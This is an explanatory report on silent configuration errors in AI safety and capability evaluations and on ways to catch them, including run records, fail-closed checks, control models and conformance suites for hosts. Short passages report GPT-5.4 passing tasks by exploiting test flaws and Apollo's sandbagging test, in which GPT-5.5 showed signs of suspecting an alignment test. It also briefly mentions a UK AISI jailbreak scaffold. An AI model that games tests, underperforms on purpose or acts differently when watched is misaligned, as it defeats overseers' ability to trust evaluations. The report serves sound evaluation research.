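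Gringras registered the study's plan in advance and still found that 2,000 answers labelled Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 66 answers, from GPT-5.2, were stored with the wrong prompt, and the scaffolds ran with an output limit of 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048. The October version of the paper excludes the 2,000 mislabelled answers, but Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, had already reported that Gemini resisted sycophancy only 6.0% of the time, the lowest of the six models. Those answers make up the entire Gemini sycophancy test, so the score almost certainly belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

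Two studies are too few to establish an error rate. But people who study fragile evaluations may check their own work unusually well, so if they make several such errors in one project, the errors are probably not rare elsewhere.

### Whether errors make models look safer

There is a good argument that silent errors tend to make models look safer than they are. A test of a dangerous capability records danger only if everything works. The prompt has to arrive, the tools have to run, the answer has to come back complete, and the grader has to recognise the harm. If a step fails, the harness usually records a failure to do the dangerous task, just as it often grades a missing answer as harmless. If there are *k* steps and each works with probability *r*, independently of the others, a true rate *p* becomes

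measured rate = *p* × *r*<sup>*k*</sup>

With a true rate of 20% and five steps that each work 95% of the time, the measured rate is 15.5%.

Unequal scrutiny could make this bias worse, because developers who expect their model to be safe are more likely to look for a bug after an alarming score than after a reassuring one. Suppose 10 evaluations each contain an error that makes the model look more dangerous, and another 10 each contain an error that makes it look safer. If the developers catch 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, 2 alarming errors and 8 reassuring ones will remain, so four-fifths of the remaining errors will make the model look safer.

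No study has measured those two detection rates, but individual cases suggest that people investigate surprising results. The three government institutes looked for a cause because their results disagreed. Anthropic discovered the effect of memory limits after its scores did not match a public leaderboard. By contrast, a bug in Gringras's answer-reading code created a false 48-point gap on a test of factual recall, but the scores "looked normal enough to pass without manual inspection". Gringras found the bug only by reading the answers next to their scores.

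Whether a broken run makes a model look better or worse depends on how the harness scores broken answers. XSTest includes harmless requests that a model should answer, so a run that returns nothing can make the model look too cautious. Multiple-choice safety tests often count an unreadable answer as unsafe. In Gringras's study, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce were unreadable. Opus scored 14.7 points lower than it did without a scaffold when these answers were counted as unsafe, and 10.7 points lower when they were excluded. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, excluding unreadable answers turned a fall of 1.6 points into a rise of 0.6.

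Errors can also change a model's behaviour without breaking the run. If a harness drops a system prompt that contains safety rules, the model may look more dangerous than the public product. OpenAI's experiments suggest that an evaluator who mistook the research setup for the production one could overstate the risk a hundredfold.

Developers investigate scores that seem too low, such as a sudden drop in a coding score, because they want credit for what their models can do. Such checks are a weaker safeguard for dangerous capabilities, where a low score may be welcome, and they don't help when an error moves a score by only a few points within the expected range. Researchers presenting a new attack have the opposite incentive, so they are likely to debug the runs in which the attack failed and accept those in which it worked.

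The argument is therefore convincing for attack and dangerous-capability tests that developers run on their own models, but it doesn't extend to safety benchmarks in general. The bugs in *SafetyRepro* changed individual results a lot but barely changed the average score. Counting known errors by direction wouldn't settle the question either, because the count would leave out errors whose results looked too normal for anyone to check.

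## Recording what was actually run

A saved configuration file contains only the settings the evaluators requested. If the harness or the host changed a setting, the file still holds the requested value, and rerunning it on the same software repeats the change. The hypothetical harness described earlier changed a requested temperature of 0 to 1.0. A second team using that harness and the same file would also test at 1.0 and would probably get a similar score. Both teams would take the match as confirmation of how the model behaves at temperature 0.

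A run file omits the defaults, which change between software versions, and any values that came from environment variables or a forgotten site file. The same file can therefore give a different result on other software that nobody can explain.

A default setting cut the questions off Li and colleagues' longest prompts. A run file wouldn't have revealed this default either, but a log of prompt lengths would have shown many prompts of exactly 2,048 tokens. The short running times were another clue. After the fixes, the average configuration took about 430 seconds instead of 180, because the models were now processing whole prompts. The team had also kept all 612 old scores, so it could compare them with the new ones without running the faulty code again.

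Original answers are just as useful to other teams. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared individual scores with the official ones. This exposed two problems that nobody could have found by reading HELM's recipes. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia models were empty and HELM had scored them as zero, while the rerun produced text and slightly higher scores. On another test, the same recipe selected different examples from the dataset because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order.

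### Requested, resolved and observed values for one run

A more useful record gives three values for each setting: the one the evaluators requested, the one the harness resolved (and which layer supplied it), and the one that actually ran, according to the evidence. In this invented example, the evaluators run model A on their own server and pay another company to run model G, the grader.

| Item | Requested | Resolved, with its layer | Observed, with the evidence |
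|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | model A, July version | model-a-0714 (run file) | model-a-0714 for all 2,541 answers (server's replies) |
| Weights | the developer's published files | a local folder (run file) | hash 9f3c…, matching the developer's (calculated at loading) |
| Harness | version 2.3 | version 2.3, commit 4be1… (installed package) | the same (harness log) |
| Inference engine | version 1.8 | not a harness setting | **version 1.7** (server's start-up log) |
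| Test prompts | version 3, 256 prompts | version 3, hash 71d0… (task code) | 256 different prompts (transcripts) |
| System message | none | none (task code) | **today's date** (full text sent to the model) |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 (run file) | 0 (server's request log) |
| Output limit | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens (core file) | 38 answers reached it (stop reasons) |
| Grader | model G, June version | "model-g", an alias (site file) | **June version for 2,100 grades, September version for 431** (grader's replies) |
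| Grader temperature | 0 | **blank** (no layer) | **unknown** (the host doesn't return it) |
| Number of answers | 2,560 | 256 × 10 (command line) | 2,541 received, 2,531 graded |

The run file would not have shown any of the entries in bold. The grader's alias, which moved to a new version partway through the run, is probably the most serious. Because the evaluators saved the answers, they can regrade them all with one version.

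The numbers of planned and graded answers show how uncertain the score is. If 51 of the 2,531 graded answers were failures, the failure rate among them is 2.0%. But another 29 planned answers have no grade, so the rate for the full test could be anywhere from 2.0% to 3.1%.

A matching hash is strong evidence that the server loaded the developer's exact files. Evaluators who test a model through an API can't calculate a hash, so they have to record the dated model name that the host returns, which is only as reliable as the host. They often have to enter "unknown" for the engine, which is better than entering a plausible default. Batzner and colleagues' format also avoids guesses by leaving out settings that nobody knows.

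The record should also include transcripts, because some corrections depend on them. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

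Software should fill in most of this record. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Cards* that forms and checklists duplicate work evaluators have already done, and that few people have adopted such documentation in the past. A form filled in by hand would also tend to repeat the error, since evaluators would write down the temperature they believe they used.

### What existing formats keep

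Inspect's logs come closest to a three-part record. They include installed package versions, generation settings, limits, every prompt and answer, token counts, stop reasons and error messages. They also record both the requested model and the one that served each answer.

garak's run report begins with the configuration that garak holds after loading its files and the command line. It then lists each attempt with its prompt, answers and detector scores. The opening entry may not include the defaults that plugins fill in later.

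Li and colleagues propose a disclosure template, the GRID card, to help readers tell whether a headline score is typical. It lists the resolved template, sampling, number of examples, scoring method and quantization, plus a hash of the weights. It also gives the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of configurations, and how often a pass or a ranking changes within that set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a set in which its model looks good, and suggest that someone other than the developer should govern any version for official use. The card also has no observed values. If the team had filled one in before finding its bugs, it would have listed five worked examples for runs in which the models never saw the question.

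Shared schemas are meant to put results from many sources into one format. One example is Every Eval Ever, made by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluations. The schema has fields for who ran the test, the model and its host, the settings and the results, plus an optional file of individual answers. Its database can keep conflicting results side by side, such as the MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 that LLaMA 65B got on different harnesses.

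Where possible, its converter for Inspect logs replaces the requested model name with a more exact one from the answers, so "gpt-4o-mini" becomes "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". This helps if both names refer to the same model, but if a different model answered, the conversion could erase the evidence of the switch. A reviewer quoted in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* asked how the schema would handle routers and delegation, and was told that support for several models would come later.

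| Format | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | settings, package versions, full transcripts, requested and serving models | changes that the host doesn't report; usually, the layer behind each value |
| garak run report | loaded configuration, prompts, answers, detector scores | changes at the host; possibly some plugin defaults |
| Li and colleagues' GRID card | resolved settings, weights hash, range of scores | observed values; system prompts, moderation, routing, API version and region |
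| Batzner and colleagues' schema | source, model, harness, known settings, results | requested and serving models side by side; runs with several models |

Few published results report even basic settings. The host is missing or unknown for more than 98% of results in the Every Eval Ever database, and Pape and colleagues found that papers rarely name their inference engine. Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric for the temperature, the output limit and, for agents, a few more fields. At least one of these fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations.

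These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. About 71% of the results in the database come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and a program that copies a table of scores can easily miss a temperature setting given in an appendix. A more informative comparison covers 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

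### What official and industry guidance asks for

The most specific official advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that outside evaluators keep full logs for both the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings. It also recommends labeling each log with the purpose of the run, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final test, and documenting whether the model's safeguards were on.

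The guidance formally excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, although the International Network notes that many of the practices also suit tests of agents. It doesn't rank the practices for evaluators who can't follow all of them.

NIST's AI 800-2 guidance is voluntary. The agency took comments on the January draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network was still citing that draft in July. Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's statement that it focuses on measuring capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In August, NIST opened a second evaluation draft, AI 200-2, for comment until 6 October.

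The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether the results carry over to real use) and reproducibility. Reproducibility alone offers little protection against silent errors, because a run at the wrong temperature can be repeatable, though it would fail the internal validity requirement.

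OpenAI's advice, from May 2026, is a company's proposal for future standards and binds nobody. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- enough about the tasks to show what they measure
- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, scaffold (which OpenAI calls a harness) and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods used to draw out the result
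- the checks for refusals, cheating, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance

Neither OpenAI nor the International Network asks evaluators to list requested and observed values side by side. A team could therefore follow either one's advice and still unknowingly report a temperature setting that its host had ignored.

### What outsiders can verify

When the weights and servers are private, outsiders need a reason to believe the record. The easiest evidence to provide is a digital signature. Software calculates a hash of the log and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the log hasn't changed since it was signed. This takes almost no computing time, but it doesn't prove that the log was correct in the first place. A developer could also run a test ten times, sign the best run and delete the rest. Publishing the list of planned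 runs and a hash of the settings in advance would make this harder. If a host signed each answer together with the model's name, readers could rule out tampering by the evaluators or a reseller, but they would still have to trust the host to name the right model.

Attested hardware provides evidence about the run itself. A secure processor hashes the program it loads, and the program hashes the weights and the test files. The processor then signs these hashes with a key the manufacturer built in. Outsiders who know what the program does can confirm that it ran on weights with a particular hash, without seeing the weights.

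This would catch a host that swapped in a cheaper model, but not a bad setting. A program that contained the line "temperature = temperature or 1.0" would receive a valid certificate every time. The certificate also wouldn't prove that customers get the same weights, unless the public service ran on attested hardware too. Cai and colleagues found only a small loss of speed in their test with one graphics processor, but the loss may differ for the largest models, which run on many processors. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

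Assessors with inside access can judge whether a run made sense, which neither signatures nor secure hardware can establish. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, have seen reasoning traces in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Apollo used them in a test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if it knew a high score might block its release. The model's correct answers would have been reassuring without the traces, which showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control condition.

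Giving assessors access can also improve the developer's own records, as happened when Anthropic prepared its incident material for METR. But inside assessment takes weeks of work by scarce specialists and depends on the company's cooperation. The public sees the assessors' conclusions, usually without the evidence, and the company may keep some control over what the assessors publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October review.

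### One standard configuration or a tailored one

Evaluators disagree about which configuration to run. Some give every model the same prompts, tools and limits, so that a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. Others adapt the configuration to each model to find out how much it can do.

The best argument for tailoring is that a poor configuration hides abilities that a determined user would find. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of the task to keep the important context. A test of dangerous capabilities that leaves out such a feature underestimates the danger.

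Tailoring has its own bias, since evaluators may work harder on one model than on another. They may also choose a configuration that scored highest by chance. If they try ten equally good configurations, and random variation gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to tune the configuration on one set of questions and report the score on another, and suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. On a 256-prompt test, that leaves 51 to 77 prompts for the final score, which makes it much less precise.

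Standard configurations avoid this problem and make trends easier to follow. METR measures time horizons with shared tasks, shared scoring and a small set of scaffolds. When it expanded the tasks and moved to Inspect, it disclosed the change and retested models. But even a shared scaffold may suit some models better than others. OpenAI suggests its own Codex command-line tool as one option, and its models may well have had more training with Codex than competing models have.

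The configuration should depend on the claim. A ranking needs a standard configuration, and an estimate of the most a model can do needs a tailored one. Tests of safeguards need the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount. The International Network adds that the grading should always be the same for all models, even if the prompts and settings differ.

Both approaches need the same record. A configuration is only standard if every model received it, and a host that ignored the reasoning-effort setting for one of them would spoil the comparison. A tailored result is hard to judge without the settings that the evaluators tried and rejected, the questions they used for tuning and the budget for each attempt. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure repeated attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*,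 and the attempts are independent, that is

expected cost per success = *c* / *p*

An attack that costs $20 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs about $1,000 per success, which many criminals could afford. The success rate alone would make the attack look much less threatening. If the harness silently lost half the successful answers, the calculated cost per success would double to $2,000.

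### What evaluators can't publish

Some of this record is dangerous or private. To test GPT-5.5's safeguards, UK AISI's experts used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the same jailbreak to successive malicious requests. Publishing the scaffold in full would give attackers a working tool. Transcripts of biology tests may contain usable instructions, and those from Anthropic's incidents presumably include information about real people. Publishing test questions also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not, which makes later scores less meaningful.

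OpenAI makes all its reporting recommendations subject to security and confidentiality but doesn't specify who should decide what to withhold, so developers could classify any embarrassing detail as confidential. The temperature, output limit, software versions and number of missing answers would rarely help an attacker, so evaluators can usually publish them even when they have to withhold every prompt.

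For the rest, they can publish a hash and show the files to an assessor. The Every Eval Ever schema already has fields for the checksum and number of rows of the separate file of answers, so the summary can be public while the file stays private. An assessor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has changed it. This works for long files, but a hash alone doesn't conceal a short entry such as the temperature, because anyone could hash a few likely values and see which one matched. To conceal a short entry, evaluators should add a long random string to it before hashing and give that string only to the assessor.

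## Catching configuration errors before results are used

A complete record can reveal a wrong setting only if someone reads it, and the evaluators may have published the score by then. Automatic checks can stop a faulty run earlier. For example, finding a misspelled option before the first prompt takes seconds and can save the evaluators from having to repeat the evaluation.

### Failing closed

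Software fails closed when it stops with an error because a setting is missing or unknown, instead of continuing with a substitute. A harness could do this before every run:

```
for each name in the settings:
    stop if no part of the harness reads that name
for each setting that has no safe default:
    stop if nobody has supplied a value
resolve the configuration, including plugin defaults
stop if any resolved value differs from the requested one
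```

The first check would catch the misspelled "generation" in the invented harness. The second check needs a list of settings with no safe default. The target model, the grader and network access belong on the list because a wrong default for any of them changes what the test measures. The number of parallel workers can have a default because it doesn't change what the test measures.

The final comparison works only if the requested values come from somewhere other than the files the harness loads. In the example, the cap of 50 prompts was not in the run file, so comparing that file with the resolved configuration would not have revealed it. Evaluators can avoid this by writing a short plan beforehand with the values they intend to report. Few people would read a configuration printout, like the one from garak's --list_config option, line by line before every scan, but a script can compare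 it with the plan.

In Inspect, test authors can write ModelRole("grader", required=True) to raise an error when nobody has assigned a model to the grader role. This prevents the target model from becoming its own grader by default. But as UK AISI describes it, the option only checks that someone has assigned a grader. Evaluators could still assign the target model by mistake, and the grader would still run at its provider's default temperature. The option also has no effect if the test's code already names a grader.

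Inspect's fail-on-refusal option, which turns a blocked request into an error, has more limits. UK AISI lists several:

- By default, the first refusal stops the whole evaluation. Evaluators who want to record the failed item and continue need to add --no-fail-on-error.
- Retries come first. One of Inspect's ready-made agents, deepagent(), retries a refused step three times, so the item fails only after four refusals in a row.
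- An outside agent program that runs in the same process as Inspect may catch the error and carry on. If the program runs in a sandbox, the item fails regardless.
- If a tool server asks Inspect for a model's answer and the model refuses, the server receives the error and the item doesn't fail.

Retries can hide many refusals. If a classifier declines a request half the time, and each attempt is independent, only one step in 16 ends in an error after three retries. The option also reacts only when the service reports that a filter stopped the answer. It doesn't detect a model writing "I can't help with that" as an ordinary reply, or a refusal that a fallback model has already replaced with its own answer.

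### Trying out settings at the start

Some faulty settings cause no trouble at first because the program doesn't use them until later. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin et al., 2016) calls these latent errors. In one case, a Squid user entered a path to a program that didn't exist. Squid needed the program only when it rotated its logs, so it ran normally for days and then hung for more than seven hours. At one large storage company, latent errors caused 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones.

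The researchers' tool, PCheck, makes a program try out its settings at startup. It works in four steps:

1. It finds where the program loads a setting and follows the value through the source code.
2. It copies the instructions that use the value into a separate checking function.
3. It replaces any instruction with side effects. For example, instead of opening a file for writing, the function checks whether the program would be able to.
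4. It runs the function at the end of startup and reports the setting if an instruction fails.

PCheck caught 15 of 21 latent errors that had caused real failures, and 29 of 37 new ones that Xu and colleagues had found in six systems. On 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, it reported 282 genuine errors and raised three false alarms. The checks took less than a second per program.

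The grader is an obvious place for a latent error, because the harness may not call it until the target model has answered. A harness could test for such errors in advance by sending the grader one sample answer, starting and stopping a container, calling each tool once and requesting a single token from every model in the run. This would catch an expired password or a retired grader before the evaluators paid for thousands of answers.

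PCheck would not catch most silent errors. It looks for failures such as error codes, so it can't detect a legal value that does the wrong thing. It also produced no checks for many on/off and numeric options in Apache, MySQL and Squid, because the programs can run normally with any value. Temperature, the output limit and the number of answers per prompt are options of this kind. PCheck would have missed all three errors in the invented harness.

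### Running software tests with the real settings

Developers already write tests that specify how their software should behave, but they usually run them with default settings. Sun and colleagues rerun these tests with the settings that are about to go live, and call the result "ctests". But a test that requires the default port number, for instance, would fail with any other valid port. The researchers therefore try each test with up to three other valid values of a setting, and don't use it to check that setting if it fails. They obtained 7,974 ctests from the existing tests of five systems.

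The ctests caught 51 of 64 configuration failures that users had reported, and 62 after the researchers edited a few of the tests by hand. They estimate that PCheck would have caught at most 41. The ctests did less well on 1,055 planted misconfigurations, missing 300 of them:

| Why the ctests missed the error | Number |
|---|---|
| No test exposed its effect | 184 |
| The program corrected the value | 48 |
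| No test had a rule for judging the effect | 42 |
| The program hid the consequences | 26 |

The result of 62 out of 64 probably overstates how well ctests catch silent errors. In 58 of the 62 cases, the ctest failed because the program threw an exception, and in only three because the program's behaviour broke a rule written into the test. A silent error throws no exception, so a ctest can catch it only with such a rule. Errors that the program corrects automatically are a particular problem. The server program ZooKeeper, for example, replaces one setting with 3 if the user enters anything lower, and writes a warning to its log. Sun and colleagues classify such cases as having no observable symptom. If an evaluation harness raised a temperature of 0 in the same way, the score would come from a different temperature than the one the user set.

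An evaluation harness could use the same idea with a fake model:

```
load every settings file, environment variable and option, as in the real run
send the requests to a local server that records them and returns a fixed answer
run the whole test
compare the recorded requests with the plan
```

Running the harness against a fake model that records the requests it receives would catch all three errors in the invented harness, because the fake model would receive 250 requests at temperature 1.0 instead of 2,560 at temperature 0. It would also have caught Coveo's problem, since the recorded requests would have contained no temperature. The fake model should be a server outside the harness, so that requests pass through the real plugins, which may change them. This test can't detect anything the real host does.

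### Controls with known answers

Evaluators can also check the host and the grader by testing models whose scores they already know. One control should be known to fail, such as an open model with little safety training that gave harmful help with 90% of the same requests in earlier runs. Another should be known to refuse nearly all the requests. Both controls should use the same host, harness and grader as the target.

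If the first control falls from 90% to 60%, something has gone wrong, perhaps because prompts were cut off or the grader changed. The refusing control is less informative, because a harness that lost every answer and graded the empty replies as harmless would still give it the expected perfect score. It mainly helps find errors that make models look dangerous, such as a grader that marks gibberish as harmful.

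Smaller controls can test individual settings:

- To find out whether the software cuts off long prompts, evaluators can put a code word at the end of the longest one and ask the model to repeat it.
- They can send one open-ended prompt 20 times and compare how much the answers vary with what they would expect at the requested temperature.
- They can give the grader a few answers with known labels, including plain refusals and empty replies.
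- Before an agent starts, a script in the test environment can try to reach an outside address, which should be impossible if the network is closed. Anthropic learned that its network was open only when it reviewed old runs.

### Conformance suites for hosts

A conformance suite is a shared set of tests that checks whether a host serves a particular model correctly. When Artificial Analysis found large differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b, including Azure ignoring the effort setting, Willison wrote that such a suite would help enormously. But he pointed out that models don't give identical answers even at temperature 0, so a suite can't simply compare text. He then learned that OpenAI had added a compatibility test to the published gpt-oss code so hosts could check features such as the format for tool calls.

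Such tests can sometimes be run on a laptop. *gpt-oss* (Willison, 2025) describes running one of OpenAI's evaluations for the gpt-oss models this way. The evaluation consisted of 30 mathematics questions, each put to the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, eight times, and took about three and a half hours.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, built a broader suite after users reported odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of these scores. The suite first tests whether the host enforces the model's rules for temperature, top-p and similar settings. A host that passes all of these tests moves on to the benchmarks, which each check for different faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks basic image handling, while long mathematics answers expose memory bugs and quantization damage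 that short answers can miss.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that an earlier version checks tool calls by sending the host a set of official prompts, then comparing the tool calls and the reason each answer stopped with those from Moonshot's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using this check on the vLLM engine and advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

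Moonshot's full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so few evaluators would run it before every test. A host could instead run it after each software update and publish the result. But none of the suite's benchmarks measures refusals, so a host that added its own content filter could pass the suite even if the filter changed a safety score. Evaluators would therefore also need a model equality test with hazardous prompts.

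### How many items a control needs

A control's score varies by chance, so evaluators have to decide in advance how many items they need to recognise a real change. Suppose the control normally scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and would score *p*<sub>2</sub> with the wrong setting. The number of items needed in each of the two runs is about

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

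The two *z* values come from the bell curve. At 5% significance, the evaluators accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96. At 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84. The first factor is then (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

Azure's median score for gpt-oss-120b was 80.0% when it ignored the effort setting, and 93.3% after the fix. For these scores,

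*n* = 7.85 × (0.0622 + 0.16) / 0.1333² ≈ 98

so about 100 items per run are enough. Smaller changes need far more:

| Normal score | Score with the wrong setting | Items per run |
|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 80.0% | about 100 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 80% | 75% | about 1,100 |
| 82% | 80% | about 6,000 |
| 52% | 50% | about 9,800 |

A control can catch a large error with little computation, but testing for a two-point shift may take more computation than the evaluation itself. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. If evaluators collected one answer per question from each host, they would notice a gap as large as Azure's only about a third of the time.

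The formula assumes independent items, but repeated answers to one question are not fully independent. At temperature 0 they may be nearly identical and add almost no information. At higher temperatures they help when comparing hosts, because the model should answer each question correctly at the same rate on both.

Using the same questions in both runs can reduce the number further. Only the questions with different results then matter, and the formula becomes approximately

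*n* = 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* is the share of questions that only the first run gets right and *b* the share that only the second does. If *a* is 3% and *b* is 1%, evaluators can detect the two-point difference with about 800 questions instead of 6,000. If the runs disagree more often, for instance with *a* at 11% and *b* at 9%, they need about 3,900.

### Counts and transcripts

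After the run, the harness should compare the number of tests in the evaluators' plan with the numbers of requests, answers and grades. If the harness in the invented example took the planned number from its resolved settings instead, it would find 250 answers for 250 planned tests and wrongly report that the run was complete.

Evaluators can tolerate fewer missing answers when the score is close to the limit for release. The reason an answer is missing also matters. Inspect marks an answer whose grade it couldn't read as "grader_failed", so evaluators can count these separately from answers that never arrived.

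Counts can't show whether the text makes sense, so somebody also has to read transcripts. The chance of catching a fault in a random sample follows the same formula as the chance of seeing a rare failure in repeated answers:

| Share affected | Chance of seeing it in 30 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

Reading 30 transcripts is a good way to find a missing chat template, but not to find a fault that affects one answer in a hundred. Evaluators are more likely to find rare faults if they also sample from groups where faults are likely, such as the shortest answers, those that reached the output limit and those from each probe. They should include answers that the grader marked as harmless, because reading only those marked as harmful won't reveal harm that the grader missed. They should also read the full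 prompt that the model received, including anything the serving software added.

Software can search every transcript for known patterns. For example, UK AISI publishes a short scanner that lists each answer from a fallback model with a link to its place in the log. But a scanner finds only the patterns its author thought to look for, so it can't fully replace human readers.

### Testing the checks with planted faults

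Evaluators can test their checks by planting configuration faults and counting how many the checks catch. *ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) did this with databases and web servers. Its tool imitates mistakes people make, such as pressing a neighbouring key, leaving out a line, copying an option into the wrong section or borrowing one from another program. For each fault, the tool writes an altered configuration file, starts the program and has it perform a simple task, such as creating a database table and querying it.

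In one experiment, the researchers deleted options and introduced typos in names and values:

| Program | Faults planted | Caught at startup | Caught by the task | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 327 | 270 | 1 | 56 (17%) |
| Postgres | 98 | 76 | 0 | 22 (22%) |
| Apache | 120 | 46 | 6 | 68 (57%) |

The simple tasks caught only 7 of the 545 faults. Some of the ignored faults were harmless, such as a change of capital letters in an option's name, but others were not. MySQL, for example, read "1M0" as 1M, although the user most likely meant 10M. Postgres did reject one plausible typo, 15600 instead of 153600, because another setting required a higher value.

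ConfErr's scoring needs a change before evaluators can use it. When a program starts and completes its task, Keller and colleagues record that it handled the fault successfully. In an evaluation, this could be the worst outcome. A better method compares each faulty run with a clean one:

| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| The harness stops before the run and names the setting | caught early |
| A control, a count or a reader raises an alarm before release | caught late |
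| No alarm, but the requests or answers differ from the clean run | missed |
| No alarm, and nothing differs | harmless, so left out |

A team can test its checks by planting configuration faults and measuring the detection rate, which is the share of faults caught, excluding those that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a team plants 60 faults, of which 10 are harmless. If it catches 30 of the others early and 12 late, and misses 8, its detection rate is 42/50, or 84%. Even if it caught all 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The team should compare requests and answers instead of scores, because a wrong temperature can leave the score unchanged by chance. It also needs several runs without planted faults to separate real differences from ordinary variation and to measure how often the checks raise false alarms.

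The cases in earlier sections suggest which faults to plant:

| Planted fault | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled option | rejection of unknown names |
| No grader assigned | required grader role |
| A plugin that changes temperature 0 to 1.0 | recorded requests |
| A forgotten cap in a site file | count against the plan |
| Prompts cut off at 2,048 tokens | code word at the end |
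| One answer in five replaced with an empty reply | count of usable answers |
| A smaller model behind the right name | control model or equality test |
| An open network | connection attempt |

Someone who won't read the transcripts should plant the faults, so that the readers don't know what to look for. The team must label every faulty run and restore the settings afterwards, or the exercise could itself cause a silent configuration error. The team should test the open network with a harmless script, never with an agent instructed to attack something. Li, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that running error-injection tests continuously could reduce failures in live software. The same probably applies to evaluations, because hosts and harnesses change between runs.

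### Objections to strict checks

Strict tools can cause old scripts to fail. When Sun and colleagues ran ctests on 92 published configuration files, the tests flagged 85 values as faulty, but 76 of these were correct in their original environment. Those 76 failed because the test machine lacked certain files or addresses, or because the software had changed. For example, a newer version of the program Alluxio required capital letters where an older file had "Always".

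Stopping with such an error is still better than running with a substitute value, and tool developers can reduce the inconvenience by continuing to accept old option names, as garak's developers do. The greater danger is that when a harmless extra line stops an overnight run, the evaluator will add `--skip_unknown` to the script and never remove it. A reasonable compromise is to allow exceptions during development, but require every check to pass in the final run and print any exception next to the score.

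Warnings are less disruptive than errors, but people ignore them, especially if many are false. If a team runs 20 independent statistical checks at 5% significance, a faultless run will trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per check reduces that to about 5%, but nearly doubles the number of items each control needs. Checks that compare exact values don't have this problem, so they can safely stop a run. Statistical alarms are better for holding back a result until someone has investigated.

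A control model can't reveal a configuration error that doesn't affect it. If a host drops the reasoning-effort setting only for the target model, a control from another developer will get its usual score. A control with no safety classifier will never show that a fallback model is answering the target's most hazardous prompts. An earlier version of the target on the same host is usually the best control, because it shares the most software and settings with the target. But even that version may have a different classifier or default effort level, so evaluators also need evidence from the target's own answers, including which model served each answer, why the answer ended and how many reasoning tokens were used.
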